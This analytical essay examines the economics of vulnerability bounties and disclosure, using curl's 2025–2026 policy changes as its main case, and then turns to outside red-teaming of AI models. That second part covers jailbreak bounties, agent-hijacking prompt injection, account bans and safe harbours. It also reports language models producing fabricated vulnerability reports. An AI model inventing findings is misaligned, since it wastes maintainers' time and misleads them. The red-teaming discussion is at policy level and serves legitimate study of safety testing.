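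Easier discovery also changes the answer to Rescorla's question. If attackers have the same tools as testers, they will probably find most of the same flaws. With p_r at 90%, publishing reduces the expected damage if secret attacks do even 11% as much damage as public ones. This strengthens the case for somebody to find and report each flaw. But when another honest tester would have reported it the same day, the first report gives the developer only a few extra hours.

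The researcher's incentives may differ from the developer's. A bounty for the first valid report can pay her the same whether the developer fixes the flaw next week or next year. But slow fixes raise her risk of filing a duplicate. Under coordinated disclosure, they may also delay other testers' write-ups, which makes those testers' work less useful to her when she decides whether to continue.

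## Bounty and disclosure rules changed in 2025 and 2026

In 2025 and 2026, some open-source projects could no longer keep up with reading vulnerability reports and checking whether the flaws were real. They changed what they pay for, which reports they accept and when they publish them. This changed what testers can expect to gain and to learn from one another. None of these changes was a controlled experiment, and several coincided with large improvements in AI tools.

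### How curl stopped paying for reports

curl is a free program and code library for transferring data, with perhaps 30 billion installations. The project opened a bounty programme on HackerOne in April 2019. Daniel Stenberg, who founded curl and is still one of its lead developers, writes in *The end of the curl bug-bounty* (2026) that the programme paid over $100,000 for 87 confirmed vulnerabilities.

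In the early years, more than 15% of reports described real vulnerabilities, but in 2025 fewer than 5% did. Stenberg puts much of the blame on "AI slop", reports of flaws that a language model had invented. Other reports got worse too, perhaps because AI had misled the reporters in less obvious ways, and many reporters argued at length that a flaw was severe but would not help fix it. Stenberg also suggests that researchers may have found the easy flaws in the first five years, which would have lowered the share even if nobody's reports had got worse. In one week of December 2025, twelve reports came in through HackerOne and the team confirmed none of them, according to Stenberg's newsletter *Daniel's week* (20 December 2025). Good reports were still arriving, some by email.

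curl ended its bounty on 31 January 2026 to remove the incentive for invented reports, and moved its security reporting from HackerOne to GitHub. Reports became less frequent, although *Daniel's week* of 12 February 2026 mentions that some slop had already reached the new inbox. Two weeks later, Stenberg (2026) wrote in *curl security moves again* that the flood had mostly stopped, but that the move to GitHub might be part of the reason. GitHub lacked features the team needed, such as a way to publish invalid reports, so curl returned to HackerOne on 1 March, still without paying for reports.

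Reports then surged again, but they were much better. They were arriving at a little over twice the 2025 rate, according to *Daniel's week* of 11 April 2026. *Daniel's week* of 18 May 2026 describes 18 reports in 24 hours, as many as the project had received in two months two years earlier. By late May the average was more than one a day, Stenberg wrote in *The pressure*. The share of reports confirmed as vulnerabilities had returned to about 15–16%, according to daily.dev's *High-Quality Chaos*, a summary of one of Stenberg's posts.

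| Period | Payment and channel | Reports | Confirmed vulnerabilities |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before 2025 | Bounty, HackerOne | About two a week in 2024 | Above 15% |
| 2025 | Bounty, HackerOne | Three or four a week for part of the year | Below 5% |
| February 2026 | No payment, GitHub | Fewer | No figure |
| From March 2026 | No payment, HackerOne | More than one a day by late May | About 15–16% |

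Ending payment probably did not cause the improvement in quality. In an informal poll for *High-Quality Chaos* (Stenberg, 2026), people from more than two dozen projects reported the same trend. One of the projects was Firefox, whose maker pays bounties. When a reader asked what curl had changed, Stenberg replied, "we changed nothing, the tooling changed". Ending payment may explain the drop in February, but the drop lasted about a month and coincided with the change of platform.

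Payment alone also cannot explain why curl had received so many bad reports. HackerOne compared curl with other open-source projects that paid bounties, including Ruby, Node and Rails, and found that their report numbers had stayed flat or fallen slightly. Stenberg still suspects that money was a large part of the cause, but considers the question open.

The size of the rewards may have mattered, because a small bounty can attract careless reports without making long searches worthwhile. Rewards averaged roughly $1,150 per confirmed flaw. The researcher in the running example, who has a 0.2 chance of a find in each week on a good product, would expect $230 a week from the bounty, compared with $2,000 from her client. But someone who can produce a report in ten minutes with an AI tool would expect $11.50 from it even if only one such report in a hundred were valid.

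Valid reports became more frequent without the bounty, rising from less than one every five weeks in 2025 to about one a week in spring 2026, on the rounded figures in the table. This doesn't show that independent researchers stayed. Most of the reports waiting at the beginning of September came from the security company Aisle, according to *Daniel's week* of 5 September 2026. Aisle had publicised its curl finds on its own blog, so it had a reason to search even without a bounty. Individuals who needed the money may have left even though the number of reports rose.

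### What invalid reports cost other testers

Stenberg (2025) writes in *Death by a thousand slops* that each report to curl occupied three or four members of a team of seven for half an hour to three hours each, which adds up to between 1.5 and 12 hours of work. If the average was four hours, the team would spend about 27 hours for each vulnerability it confirms when 15% of reports are valid, and 80 hours when 5% are.

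This work delays everyone's results. Suppose a team can check ten reports a week, and both the arrival of reports and the time each one takes vary at random. In the simplest model of a queue, the average time from report to verdict is 1/(10 − a) weeks, where a is the number of reports arriving per week. With four reports a week, a tester waits a little over a day. With eight she waits three and a half days, and with 9.5 she waits two weeks. Even a skilled tester whose reports are all valid waits as long as everyone else.

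Stenberg wrote that in 2025 somebody at curl replied to a new report within an hour on average, but a tester still has to wait for the verdict to learn whether her find counts.

Invalid reports also make it harder to learn from other people's claims. Suppose the researcher has had four empty weeks, so she thinks there is a 29% chance that the product is good, and then hears that someone else has reported a flaw in it. As before, the other testers submit a valid report on a good product in 20% of weeks and never submit one on a bad product.

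- If nobody files invalid reports, the news proves that the product is good.
- If at least one invalid report arrives in 20% of weeks, her belief rises to 42%.
- If at least one arrives in 90% of weeks, her belief rises by less than half a percentage point.

In the last case, she has little reason to wait for other people's claims or to test longer to attract more of them. Both free riding and the encouragement effect then depend on the developer's verdicts, and the same invalid reports delay those verdicts.

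### The Internet Bug Bounty

The Internet Bug Bounty, which HackerOne runs, pools money from companies to reward people who find flaws in open-source software. It has awarded more than $1.5 million, according to Slashdot's *Internet Bug Bounty Pauses Payouts, Citing 'Expanding Discovery' From AI-Assisted Research*. The program had paid curl's bounties for many years.

The Internet Bug Bounty stopped taking new submissions on 27 March 2026. HackerOne (2026) explained that AI-assisted research was producing findings faster than open-source projects could fix them. The pause was a response to too many valid findings, a different problem from the one that led curl to close its bounty two months earlier. The Internet Bug Bounty paid only for flaws that the project had already confirmed, fixed and published, so an invalid report could waste the maintainers' time but could not earn a reward.

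Money may also have played a part. According to a press article on Blizine (2026), the programme was still paused in May, after also reducing its rewards. A HackerOne spokesperson didn't directly answer whether AI-generated reports were a reason, but said that bounty levels adjust automatically to sponsors' contributions. A drop in contributions could therefore have lowered the rewards even if the reports had not changed.

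The programme's terms had already become less favourable to testers. Its 2021 rules did not limit payment to the first finder, but by September 2023 only the first reporter of a flaw could receive a bounty. The team that issued the rewards met weekly in 2023 and monthly by April 2025. Testers also had to wait for the fix before applying. HackerOne promised to process submissions it had already received, but on a plain reading of the rules, somebody who had reported a flaw in February and was still waiting for the fix on 27 March could no longer apply. The earlier examples gave later income less weight partly because a programme might close, as happened here.

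Other projects lost their bounties as a result. Node.js' *Security Bug Bounty Program Paused Due to Loss of Funding* explains that the project had relied on the Internet Bug Bounty since 2016 and did not choose to stop paying. When HackerOne compared other projects with curl, Node was among those whose report numbers had not risen. Its testers may therefore have lost their rewards because of a surge in reports to other projects.

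### Reproducers

A developer can ask for a reproducer, a script or program that triggers the flaw. This moves part of the checking to the person who files the report and should stop claims about nonexistent flaws. It limits the number of reports much less now that AI tools can write reproducers too.

In November 2026, Anthropic's OSS Scanner, a service that searches open-source code, sent the curl project a single email with 45 claimed vulnerabilities and reproducers for them. Stenberg's *curl on OSS-Scanner* gives the curl team's verdicts.

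| Verdict | Reports |
|---|---|
| Vulnerability | 5 |
| Ordinary bug | 36 |
| Not a bug | 3 |
| Completely wrong | 1 |

Of the 45 reports, 41 identified a real problem, but only 11% identified a vulnerability. A reproducer can show that a program does something unexpected, but someone must still judge whether an attacker could use that behavior and whether any real application would run the same steps. The 11% is not strictly comparable with the 15–16% from the spring, because curl had since begun to reject some minor issues that it would once have accepted.

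Reproducers help more with serious flaws. On 15 September, Luna Tong of Anthropic sent curl a report of a flaw that could let a malicious server run code on a user's machine. The report included a complete environment for reproducing the flaw. The curl team confirmed it within hours and brought the next release forward by two weeks. Stenberg called both the report and the reproducer awesome.

Strictly requiring a reproducer would exclude people who can recognise a mistake in the code but lack the time or equipment to trigger it. This probably matters most for flaws that depend on rare timing or unusual hardware. AI tools make the requirement easier to meet, but mainly for people who can afford them. A developer could exclude fewer people by accepting reports without reproducers and checking them last, although the people who submit them would then wait longest.

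### Limits on who can report

Developers can also limit who may send a report. Node.js announced a minimum HackerOne Signal, a score based on how a person's earlier reports turned out. Stenberg has asked for reporting systems that can limit how often each person reports and set a minimum account age.

A rule based on past reports would exclude many of the people who now find flaws. Stenberg says most reports to curl come from people who have never sent it one before. They may have a record with other projects, but a skilled newcomer to the platform has no record there. After Google raised the rewards in its main programme, a small group of newcomers became unusually productive, and a strict reputation rule could have turned such people away. A limit on the number of reports per person excludes fewer newcomers, but it restricts anyone who has found several real flaws, and people can get around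 it with extra accounts.

Charging for reports would hurt careless reporters more than skilled ones, as long as the programme pays a bounty. Suppose curl still paid $1,150 and asked for a $20 deposit, refunded if the report was valid. A reporter whose submissions are valid 1% of the time would lose about $8 per report on average, while one whose submissions are valid half the time would gain $565. Without a bounty, the second reporter would lose $10 on average and have no financial reason to report. Stenberg rejected a fee because international payments and refunds would create more work, and because a fee would deter some people who had found real flaws.

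Banning AI-generated reports would now exclude nearly every reporter. According to Privacy Guides' *HackerOne Pauses Internet Bug Bounty* (2026), which cites InfoWorld, Google stopped accepting AI reports in March 2026, though this account is second-hand and the actual rule may have been narrower. Stenberg wrote that every one of the hundreds of vulnerability reports curl received in the months before autumn 2026 had involved AI to some extent, and refusing them would have left real vulnerabilities unfixed.

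The curl team also tried closing its vulnerability reporting page to everyone for all of July 2026, and received only one report, by private email. The maintainers rested and caught up with other work. Other projects that Stenberg helps with saw little reduction in reports that month, so testers in general had not stopped searching. Stenberg expected a backlog with more duplicates than usual when curl reopened, and by September there was a long queue.

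In a programme that pays the first finder, such a closure would weaken the incentive to search early. Suppose that, on average, one other person finds the same flaw during July. If the programme is open, a tester who finds it after one day has about a 97% chance of being first. If everyone has to wait until 1 August and their reports arrive in random order, her chance is 63%, whether she found the flaw after one day or on 31 July. Under those rules, she would do better to spend early July on an open programme.

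### When others learn about a find

Some rules now let other testers learn that a product has a flaw before the developer has released a fix. In July 2025, Google's Project Zero, a team that looks for flaws in widely used software, began a trial in which it publishes some details about a week after reporting a flaw. It names the vendor and product and gives the report date and disclosure deadline, but no technical details. The main aim was to help companies that build on the affected product prepare for the fix. Achieving that aim would not show whether other testers searched more or less.

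The curl project gave shorter notice of the flaw Tong had reported. About a week before the 14 October 2026 release, Stenberg announced that the release would fix a high-severity vulnerability and gave its catalogue number, but withheld all other details until then.

Since 26 October, the project has asked people to report flaws of low or medium severity as public issues on GitHub, where anyone can read them at once. Reports of high or critical severity stay private until the flaw is fixed. Over 90% of recent submissions had been below high severity. Stenberg said the project made the change because its maintainers were overloaded and hoped outsiders would help assess reports and check fixes.

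| Policy | What other testers learn before the fix | Can they avoid repeating the find? | Can they build on it? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Publication after the fix | Nothing | No | No |
| Early notice | Somebody has reported a flaw in a named product | Only by leaving the product | Hardly at all |
| Open reports | The full report and the developer's verdict | Yes | Yes |

Early notice could help testers who compete for a single reward, as immediate announcements did in Halac and colleagues' contest example. But testers must be able to trust the notice. Project Zero announces its own researchers' finds, whereas a bounty programme that announced every incoming report when only 5% were valid would tell testers very little, as the earlier calculation showed. The programme would have to check each report first, so its notices would be late whenever the queue was long.

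Open reports come closer to the models in which every result is public. The curl team labels each issue with its verdict, so testers can see which claims failed as well as which succeeded. They still can't see searches that found nothing. Open reports should also reduce duplicates, because testers can see which flaws others have already claimed.

Publishing a find leads others to search. According to Stenberg, whenever curl announces vulnerabilities and fixes, "an army of AI-using researchers" looks for similar mistakes or gaps in the fixes. The encouragement effect also requires that the first finder benefit from what these researchers discover. Since curl no longer pays a bounty, a rival's success costs her no money, and she may learn from it. But she may also lose the credit for a related flaw she would have found herself, and she can read everyone else's reports even if she contributes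 none. Stenberg's account doesn't show anyone searching longer in order to attract help from others.

Open reports also give attackers somewhat more time to exploit a flaw before users receive the fix. Stenberg accepts this risk only for flaws below high severity. Of the 22 vulnerabilities that curl fixed in its October release, 21 were in that group and would have been public from the start under the new rule.

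## Outside testing of AI systems

AI companies usually tell outside testers much less about other testers' findings than the curl project now does, and some require testers to keep a flaw secret even after the company has fixed it. Flaws in AI models also differ from ordinary software flaws in ways that affect how much one tester can learn from another.

### How flaws in AI models differ

Traditional rules for reporting vulnerabilities are based on the idea that "a bug is a bug", as the analyst Rob Enderle puts it in MSSP Alert's *HackerOne Addresses the Thorny Issue of Security Testing AI Systems*. With conventional software, anyone who repeats the steps in a good report usually gets the same result. But a language model can answer the same request differently each time, so an attack may work on one attempt and fail on the next.

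Testers therefore have to measure how often an attack works. In March, OpenAI (2026) launched a public bounty for safety flaws. It covers attacks in which an outsider's text hijacks a user's AI agent, but only if they work at least half the time. Ten attempts are too few to establish that an attack meets this threshold. An attack with a true success rate of 40% has a 37% chance of succeeding at least five times in ten, but only a 3% chance of succeeding at least 50 times in a hundred.

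Reports of failure need the same care and should state the number of attempts. Suppose the researcher thinks there is a 50% chance that a model is vulnerable to a technique, and that the technique would work on 30% of attempts if it is. One failed attempt lowers the probability that the model is vulnerable to 41%, while ten lower it to 3%. Another tester who reads only that the technique failed cannot tell which probability to use.

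Successes are often inconclusive. A jailbreak, a way of getting a model to give answers that its safeguards should block, may be narrow, working for only one question. Developers worry more about universal jailbreaks, which work on a wide range of questions. Suppose a tester finds a narrow jailbreak in 40% of weeks on a model that also has a universal one, and in 10% of weeks on a model that doesn't. If she initially put the chance of a universal jailbreak at 20%, finding a narrow one raises that to 50%. She is still unsure, so other people's later results could change what she does. The same is true in Keller and Rady's model, which has an encouragement effect.

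Different companies' models are also related targets, since a flaw in one may affect others. Suppose five developers each pay $5,000 for a certain kind of flaw, and a flaw in one model has a 60% chance of affecting each of the others. A find is worth $5,000 to a tester who can report it to only one company, but an average of $17,000 to a tester who can report it to all five and is first each time, so the second tester has reason to search longer.

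Finally, a fix may be partial. Longpre, Zhu and colleagues (2026) note in *FLARE-AI*, a paper on a new system for reporting AI flaws, that models lack a clear line between exploited and unexploited states. If a fix cuts an attack's success rate from 60% to 6%, a tester who tries the attack five times has a 73% chance of seeing no success, while an attacker who tries it fifty times has a 95% chance of at least one. Users of an online model often cannot see when the developer changes it, so a tester may not know whether her earlier failed attempts still count as evidence.

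### Fear of bans and lawsuits

Most people who test an online model need an account, which the developer can close. Longpre, Kapoor and colleagues (2024), in *A Safe Harbor for AI Evaluation and Red Teaming*, compared the policies of OpenAI, Google, Anthropic, Inflection, Meta, Midjourney and Cohere. They checked what access and legal protection each developer offered researchers, whether it explained how it enforced its rules, and whether users could appeal.

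The companies' terms prohibited much of the testing that safety researchers do, including jailbreaks. The safe harbours that existed mostly covered traditional security problems, such as unauthorised access to accounts. Meta and Anthropic reserved the right to decide alone whether a researcher had acted in good faith. OpenAI extended its safe harbour to academic research on model safety after reading a draft of the proposal. Longpre and colleagues found evidence of an appeals process only at OpenAI, Inflection and Midjourney.

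OpenAI, Anthropic, Inflection and Midjourney have reportedly suspended researchers' accounts, Midjourney most often. Midjourney repeatedly suspended an artist who was investigating whether its image generator copied existing work, and the artist soon lost hundreds of dollars in subscriptions.

Their evidence on how researchers responded comes from informal discussions among themselves and their colleagues. It leaves out people the legal uncertainty had already deterred, and nobody measured the hours researchers worked. According to these discussions, some researchers chose milder problems than they would otherwise have studied. Some shared their findings only with close contacts, or published late, because they did not know what the developer would tolerate.

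Many also waited until somebody else had done a similar test and then copied that person's methods. This resembles free riding, except that the benefit was learning how the developer would react. The first person to try a new kind of test risks a ban, and everyone else can see whether it happens.

Even a moderate risk of a ban can shorten a search considerably. With no risk of a ban, the researcher who gives up after five empty weeks has a cutoff belief of 0.26. If each week of testing carries a 10% risk of a ban, her cutoff rises to 0.35 and she gives up after three weeks. If a ban would also cost her $5,000 in other work that depends on the account, her cutoff rises to 0.47 and she gives up after one week.

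Clymer, Weinbaum and colleagues (2025) conclude in *An Example Safety Case for Safeguards Against Misuse* that red teamers who keep losing their accounts spend less time searching for ways around safeguards. In the evaluation they propose, the developer leaves the accounts open so that red teamers can keep working. It tells them when it would have banned them and adds a time penalty to their scores, which gives them a reason to avoid detection.

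Longpre and colleagues proposed two commitments for developers of public products. A legal safe harbour would commit a developer not to sue researchers who follow its disclosure rules. A technical safe harbour would also commit it to try not to suspend their accounts. Universities or other independent bodies could approve researchers in advance, or the developer could offer a transparent appeal after a suspension. Neither commitment would protect researchers from criminal charges.

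### Protections in 2025 and 2026

A year later, no major developer of these models offered comprehensive protection for outside evaluation, according to Stanford HAI's *Safeguarding Third-Party AI Research* (2025).

In January 2026, HackerOne (2026) introduced a safe harbour for AI research. Customers that adopt it agree not to take legal action over good-faith research on AI systems they own or control, to grant researchers limited exemptions from their terms of service, and to support researchers who face legal claims from others. HackerOne's customer guidance, *Safe Harbor*, adds that a company should not decide alone what counts as good faith or withdraw protection retroactively. These provisions answer two of the criticisms from 2024. The announcement does not mention account suspensions, though the exemptions might cover some of them.

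HackerOne has not said in either document how many companies have adopted the AI safe harbour. Its older safe harbour for security research, introduced in 2022, offers a rough comparison. pwnkit's *2026-05-06 HackerOne Program Audit* (2026) found that 171 (29%) of the 590 programmes visible to one researcher's account had adopted it. pwnkit makes an automated testing tool, and its count has not been independently checked. The AI safe harbour may well spread more slowly, because companies must opt in to it, while the older one is now on by default for new programmes.

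It is unclear whether Anthropic offers the AI safe harbour. On 7 May 2026, HackerOne listed only the older safe harbour for the company's vulnerability disclosure programme. But that programme had already stopped accepting reports and directed people to a new one, which may have different terms.

For ordinary security flaws, Anthropic's disclosure policy permits only the actions needed to prove that a flaw exists, according to CyberScoop's *HackerOne rolls out industry framework to support ‘good faith’ AI research*. Researchers must not reveal a flaw without notice from the company, but Anthropic says it supports their right to publish and asks only to coordinate the timing.

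Testers who use AI agents also risk being banned. pwnkit reports that under HackerOne's May 2026 rules, testers who misuse AI, for example by inventing evidence, receive a final warning, then a year's suspension, then a permanent ban. By pwnkit's count, 131 of the 590 programmes prohibit automated tools and only two expressly allow them.

### One report for several developers

A researcher who finds a flaw in several companies' models has to work out whom to tell and fill out a different form for each. In 2025, Longpre and Appel proposed a standard report and a central body, the Disclosure Coordination Center, to pass it on. The report would identify the system, describe the flaw and how to reproduce it, and name the policies the flaw violates. For harmful outputs, it would also say how often they appear. The center would send each report to the affected developers, hosting services and other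 companies, and, after a delay, to the public.

FLARE-AI puts part of this proposal into practice. Before building it, Longpre and colleagues compared 12 existing reporting systems. The number of fields ranged from 7 on OpenAI's Bugcrowd form to 53 on a form from the research organisation MITRE. Three systems allowed anonymous reports. Eight had arrangements for sharing reports with other organisations, but the researchers found little evidence that AI developers passed reports to competitors.

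FLARE-AI requires six pieces of information: the system, the type of flaw, a description, the kinds of harm, the time and an identifier for the reporter. Up to 24 more fields cover details such as evidence, steps to reproduce the flaw and whether it is already public. Reporters first say whether harm has occurred and whether somebody could exploit the flaw deliberately, and their answers determine which later questions they see. Reports involving child sexual abuse material go by a separate route to specialist authorities.

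When a reporter names a model, FLARE-AI identifies the relevant developers, coordinators such as CERT/CC, and databases of AI flaws. The reporter chooses which of them receive the report, and the software sends it to their official email addresses or directly into their systems. It does not keep a central copy. Several organisations have committed to connect to FLARE-AI.

The evidence so far concerns the form itself. Between June and August 2025, Longpre and colleagues consulted 49 experts from 32 organisations. Security researchers used early versions of it to report flaws they had already found, and their comments led to changes such as clearer terms and more "unknown" options. Future research will need to test whether people now report more flaws or developers fix them sooner.

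For flaws that earn a bounty, the time saved is probably a minor consideration. If each extra form takes a researcher half a day, and she values that time at $200, reporting to four more developers costs her $800, compared with $12,000 in expected rewards in the earlier example. But many AI flaws earn no bounty, so she isn't paid for the time she spends on their forms.

FLARE-AI informs developers more than it informs other testers. It has no public disclosure route of its own, so testers learn about a flaw only if the reporter publishes it or sends it to a database that does. Easier reporting could also produce more duplicate reports. Security researchers warned during the consultation that reports with slightly different prompts could flood recipients, and suggested grouping reports by meaning instead of by exact match.

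### Public red-teaming exercises

Developers and testers may disagree about whether an output is a flaw. Longpre and colleagues describe a 2024 pilot at DEF CON, a large hacker conference, that tested a way to settle such disputes. Participants received documents stating the model's purpose and what to test. They submitted reports with statistical evidence, and an independent panel ruled on disputes.

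An impartial panel could encourage longer searches even if testers learned nothing from each other. Suppose a developer wrongly rejects one valid report in four. A $20,000 find is then worth $15,000 on average, which raises the researcher's cutoff from 0.26 to 0.42, so she gives up after two weeks without a find instead of five. A panel that corrected every mistake would bring her back to five weeks. Longpre and colleagues think the pilot shows that structured outside testing is feasible at scale, but they give no figures on participation, disputes or hours.

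*Ask What Your Country Can Do For You* (Kennedy, Patlak and colleagues, 2025) describes three other exercises that the nonprofit Humane Intelligence ran with public bodies in late 2024. In a NIST pilot, 457 people enrolled to test a meal planner, a travel adviser and a film and television guide. The organisers chose people from the 30 highest scorers for a second exercise, which tested four companies' products in person. The third, with a Singapore government agency, tested for bias across nine countries and languages and supplied data for new benchmarks. Kennedy and colleagues, several of whom worked for the organisers, conclude that such exercises produce meaningful results.

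Large exercises continued in 2025, including one by the red-teaming platform Gray Swan Arena. Clymer and colleagues say such exercises have led to real progress in assessing safeguards, but that developers can struggle to base decisions on the results.

### Company bounties

Anthropic offered up to $15,000 for a universal jailbreak in an invitation-only programme in 2024, and up to $25,000 in a later one. Its *Model Safety Bug Bounty Program* (2026) now offers up to $35,000 for each new universal jailbreak that reveals detailed information about biological threats, and Anthropic alone decides how much to pay. Accepted applicants get free access to a copy of its latest model and safeguards for authorised testing. This should protect them from some of the bans that worried researchers in 2024.

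OpenAI's *GPT-5.5 Bio Bounty Program* (2026) took applications from April to June. It offered $25,000 for the first universal jailbreak to get past the safeguards on all five of its test questions.

OpenAI's public safety bounty excludes jailbreaks. According to SecurityWeek, it follows the rules of the company's security bounty, with some additions. The maximum reward is $7,500, according to *OpenAI Launches Bug Bounty Program for Abuse and Safety Risks*, Briefly's summary of the SecurityWeek article.

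| Programme | Entry | Prize | Secrecy | What other testers learn |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic, universal jailbreaks | By application | Up to $35,000 for each new one | Covers all finds, even after a fix | That the programme exists, and who chooses to say they take part |
| OpenAI, biological safety of GPT-5.5 | Invitation or application, with vetting | $25,000 for the first full success; OpenAI may give smaller awards for partial ones | Covers all findings and communications | The rules |
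| OpenAI, public safety bounty | Public programme | Up to $7,500 | As in its security bounty, with additions | Which kinds of flaw qualify |
| NIST pilot, 2024 | Any adult US resident | A chance to join the in-person exercise | None described | The organisers' published account |

Anthropic's and OpenAI's descriptions of these programmes do not include the number of participants or successful reports. A tester considering applying therefore cannot tell whether many people have already tried and failed or nobody has tried.

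The GPT-5.5 bounty offers a prize to the first finder and keeps finds secret, a combination that sustained the least effort in Halac and colleagues' contest example. OpenAI could reduce participants' fear that the main prize is already gone by telling them as soon as someone claims it, and it may do so privately. Anthropic's rule should cause less of this problem because a second tester can still earn a reward with a different jailbreak.

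### The case for secrecy and the case for sharing

Developers have good reason to keep a jailbreak confidential until they have fixed it. A published method could help people who would never have found it themselves, and in biology the damage could be very large. The danger also lasts longer than with most software flaws, because the fix may be partial and the same method may work on another company's model.

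These reasons do not apply equally to every finding. Anthropic's programme aims partly to collect reports of jailbreaks that are already public, and keeping those reports secret protects little. Its terms also set no date after which participants may publish a flaw that Anthropic has fixed everywhere.

The secrecy terms may leave other companies' models vulnerable. On a plain reading, a participant who finds that her jailbreak also works on a competitor's model needs Anthropic's permission to tell the competitor. If Anthropic refuses, she cannot use FLARE-AI to send the report to other affected developers, and she loses any rewards they would have paid. A clause allowing confidential reports to other developers would address this without making the method public.

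Secrecy can also help developers by preventing free riding. Suppose five testers search a model independently, each initially believing there is a 50% chance that it has flaws, and each would receive the full reward for finding them. If they publish every result, they stop after about five failures in total and have a 33% chance of missing the flaws in a model that has them. If they don't know about one another, each continues for five weeks, and the chance that all of them miss the flaws is below 1%. This takes up to 20 more weeks of work in total, and they would repeat many of each other's failures if they used similar methods.

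Testers argue for sharing because published reports show them which approaches have failed, which claims the developer accepted and where a fix may be incomplete. Outsiders can also use the reports to check whether a company's safeguards work as well as it claims. Developers could provide some of this information at little risk by publishing the number of participants, hours spent and accepted reports for each version of a model, without describing any method. These figures might discourage people from testing a model in which a long search has found little, but they would also direct effort towards models that few people have examined.

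### Where one tester's work could encourage another's

The secret bounties largely fail to meet the first condition for the encouragement effect, because outsiders never hear about discoveries that might lead them to test. They meet the second only if the developer shares reports among participants, who otherwise cannot use one another's results.

A developer could meet both conditions within a closed programme by letting participants read each other's reports once the reported flaws are fixed. Anthropic's terms forbid disclosure outside the programme, so Anthropic could do this without making the reports public. A participant would gain if the reports helped her more than the extra competition hurt her, which is more likely when the programme pays for every new jailbreak than when it pays only once.

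FLARE-AI could help meet the conditions if reporters used it to send flaws to public databases. The DEF CON procedure could also help if the panel published its decisions, because other testers would then know which claims had survived a challenge. But a single short exercise leaves testers little time to respond to others' finds, so it would work better as part of a series.

Academic research on models with downloadable weights probably comes closest to meeting both conditions now. In 2024, Longpre and colleagues observed that many researchers chose Meta's Llama models because they could test them on their own computers without risking the loss of an account. These researchers can publish their methods and use what others discover by building on them. Their reward is usually a publication, which a later paper does not take away, though a competitor who publishes first may reduce its value.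 Nobody has measured whether researchers test these models for longer because they expect others to follow.

Contracted testers may be as skilled as independent researchers and have better access to the model. CyberScoop reported that OpenAI vets the members of its red-teaming network and commissions their work, which for some is only five to ten hours a year. When a contract forbids testers to discuss their results, their work can improve the product, but other testers can't use those results to judge whether the product is worth another week of testing.
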